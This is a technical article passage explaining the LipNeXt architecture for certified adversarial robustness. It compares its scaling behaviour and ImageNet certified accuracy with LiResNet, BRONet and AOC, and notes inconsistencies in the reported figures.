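1. Add the positional embedding, which is one learned number per position, shared by all channels.
2. Multiply the channels by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift one sixteenth of the channels by one position in each of the four directions, and leave the other three quarters in place.
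4. Multiply by Rᵀ, then by a second orthogonal matrix M, and add a bias.
5. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

Without the shift, R and Rᵀ would cancel. With it, each block can choose which combinations of channels to move.

Although Hu and colleagues call the network convolution-free, steps 2 to 4 amount to an orthogonal convolution. The rows of R are split into one group that stays and four groups that move. Each group R_j gives a projection P_j = R_jᵀR_j, and the five projections add up to the identity. The merged kernel is a 3×3 cross with one projection in the centre and one at each of the four neighbours, which extends BCOP's two-tap kernel. The network multiplies each position by two c×c matrices (R and the product MRᵀ) without building this kernel, whereas an ordinary 3×3 convolution takes nine such multiplications.

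Removing the shifts lowered certified accuracy at 36/255 on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 53.6%, while shifting all channels gave 67.4%. Hu and colleagues suspect that shifting every channel destroys information about where features were.

After the last block, the network reduces each channel to the Euclidean norm of its values over the whole feature map. This pooling is 1-Lipschitz because the norms of two vectors never differ by more than the distance between the vectors. It replaces the layers that LiResNet uses here, because the manifold optimizer handles only square matrices.

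The design borrows from Transformers, which alternate between mixing positions and mixing channels. Hu, Zou and colleagues had tried certified Transformers earlier. Self-attention, the usual way of mixing positions, is not Lipschitz, so they tested a 1-Lipschitz substitute, which reached only 56.6% on CIFAR-10. A fixed mixing of positions reached 63.3%, still at least 3 points below a LiResNet of the same size.

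### Depth and width up to a billion parameters

Hu and colleagues tested how LipNeXt scales by training it on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and measuring certified accuracy at radius 1. They varied the depth both at a fixed width of 2,048 channels and at a fixed total of about a billion parameters. The parameter counts at fixed width can be calculated from the two matrices in each block.

| Depth | Parameters at width 2,048 | Certified at width 2,048 | Width at 1 billion parameters | Certified at 1 billion parameters |
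|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 67M | 22.4% | 8,192 | 28.6% |
| 16 | 134M | 24.7% | 5,792 | 29.2% |
| 32 | 268M | 26.2% | 4,096 | 30.0% |
| 64 | 537M | 26.9% | 2,896 | 29.6% |
| 128 | 1.07B | 26.8% | 2,048 | 28.9% |

At a fixed width, depth stopped helping after 64 blocks. With a billion parameters, 32 blocks did best.

The last row undermines both readings. The same configuration, with 128 blocks and 2,048 channels, has a certified accuracy of 26.8% in one experiment and 28.9% in the other. Depth was still helping at 128 blocks if 28.9% is right, but if 26.8% is right, a very deep network uses a billion parameters much less effectively than the second experiment suggests. The 2.1-point discrepancy also exceeds the 1.4-point spread among the billion-parameter networks, so the evidence for an optimum at 32 blocks is weak.

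Certified accuracy improved more steadily with width than with depth. At 32 blocks, it was 22.9%, 24.5%, 26.2%, 28.2% and 30.0% at five widths from 1,024 to 4,096 channels. Each increase in width roughly doubled the number of parameters and added between 1.6 and 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. Doubling the depth from 32 to 64 blocks added 0.7 points for the same number of extra parameters.

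### Results on full ImageNet

The full ImageNet task has 1,000 classes and images of 224×224 pixels. Hu, Zou and colleagues presented LiResNet as the first network with a deterministic certificate on this task. In their experience, Cayley, BCOP and SOC layers did not easily fit in memory at this image size. LiResNet's first layer turns each 14×14-pixel patch into one position of a 16×16 map, which keeps the maps in later layers small. The ImageNet version has 588 channels, as many as the colour values in a patch (14·14·3), so the first layer's matrix is square and need not discard anything.

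If an attacker spreads a change evenly over an image, the same radius allows a smaller change to each value in a larger image. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so altering each value by the same amount takes seven times the radius. On ImageNet, a radius of 1 allows a change of about two thirds of a step on the 255-step scale, about the same as a radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10. A radius of 36/255 on ImageNet allows less than a tenth of a step.

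Published results at the two radii are below. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius, so each has its own clean accuracy. The BRONet figures and LiResNet's results at radius 1 are the ones Hu and colleagues list.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for radius 1 | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOC | 53M | no | 42.1% | 26.3% | – | – |
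| LiResNet | 86M | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LiResNet with orthogonal dense layers | 83M | yes | 49.0% | 38.3% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86M | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86M | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | no | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2B | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The parameter count for LiResNet comes from its own paper; Hu and colleagues list 51 million.

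AOC is well behind the others at a radius of 36/255. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* marks both LiResNet entries as using extra data, but Hu, Zou and colleagues say they used no generated images on ImageNet, so extra data does not explain the 8.7-point gap to the original LiResNet. AOC's network is smaller and was trained with a different loss.

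They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network with the same number of parameters for accuracy alone. It reached 68.2% clean accuracy, 11 points more than the largest LipNeXt, but its certified accuracy at 36/255 was zero. The Lipschitz constraint alone does not limit clean accuracy, because dividing any Lipschitz network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions. The division also shrinks the margins, and accuracy drops when training has to enlarge them.

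At a radius of 36/255, the LipNeXt with two billion parameters certifies 41.2% of images, and the BRONet with 86 million parameters, trained with generated images, certifies 40.7%. This half-point difference is less than two standard errors on 50,000 validation images. LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters, though its clean accuracy is 4.7 points higher.

Without generated images, LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3.6 points. Generated images added 3.1 points to BRONet, while doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 0.9, so the extra data helped more than three doublings would at that rate. Hu and colleagues did not train LipNeXt with generated images on ImageNet, and the gain might be smaller for a network that is already large.

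The lead is clearer at radius 1, where LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of images and LiResNet 14.2%. BRONet has no figure at this radius, and LiResNet is a much smaller network, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead comes from LipNeXt's design and how much from its size.

The number of classes accounts for part of the remaining difficulty. The billion-parameter LipNeXt certified 30.0% at radius 1 on 400 classes and 21.1% on all 1,000. Hu, Zou and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained LiResNet for radius 1 on subsets of ImageNet. Going from 100 to 1,000 classes lowered an ordinarily trained network's accuracy by about 10 points, but lowered both the clean and certified accuracy of the certified network by about 30. They attribute the larger drop to the gap of twice the radius that a certified network must keep between every pair of classes, which gets harder as classes crowd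 together. Ambiguous labels and images with several objects make it worse.

Hu, Zou and colleagues also concede that studies of randomized smoothing report higher certified accuracy on ImageNet at the same radius. But smoothing takes about 100,000 forward passes to certify one image with a 0.1% chance of error, so most studies test 1% of the validation set. LiResNet certified all 50,000 validation images in under a minute.
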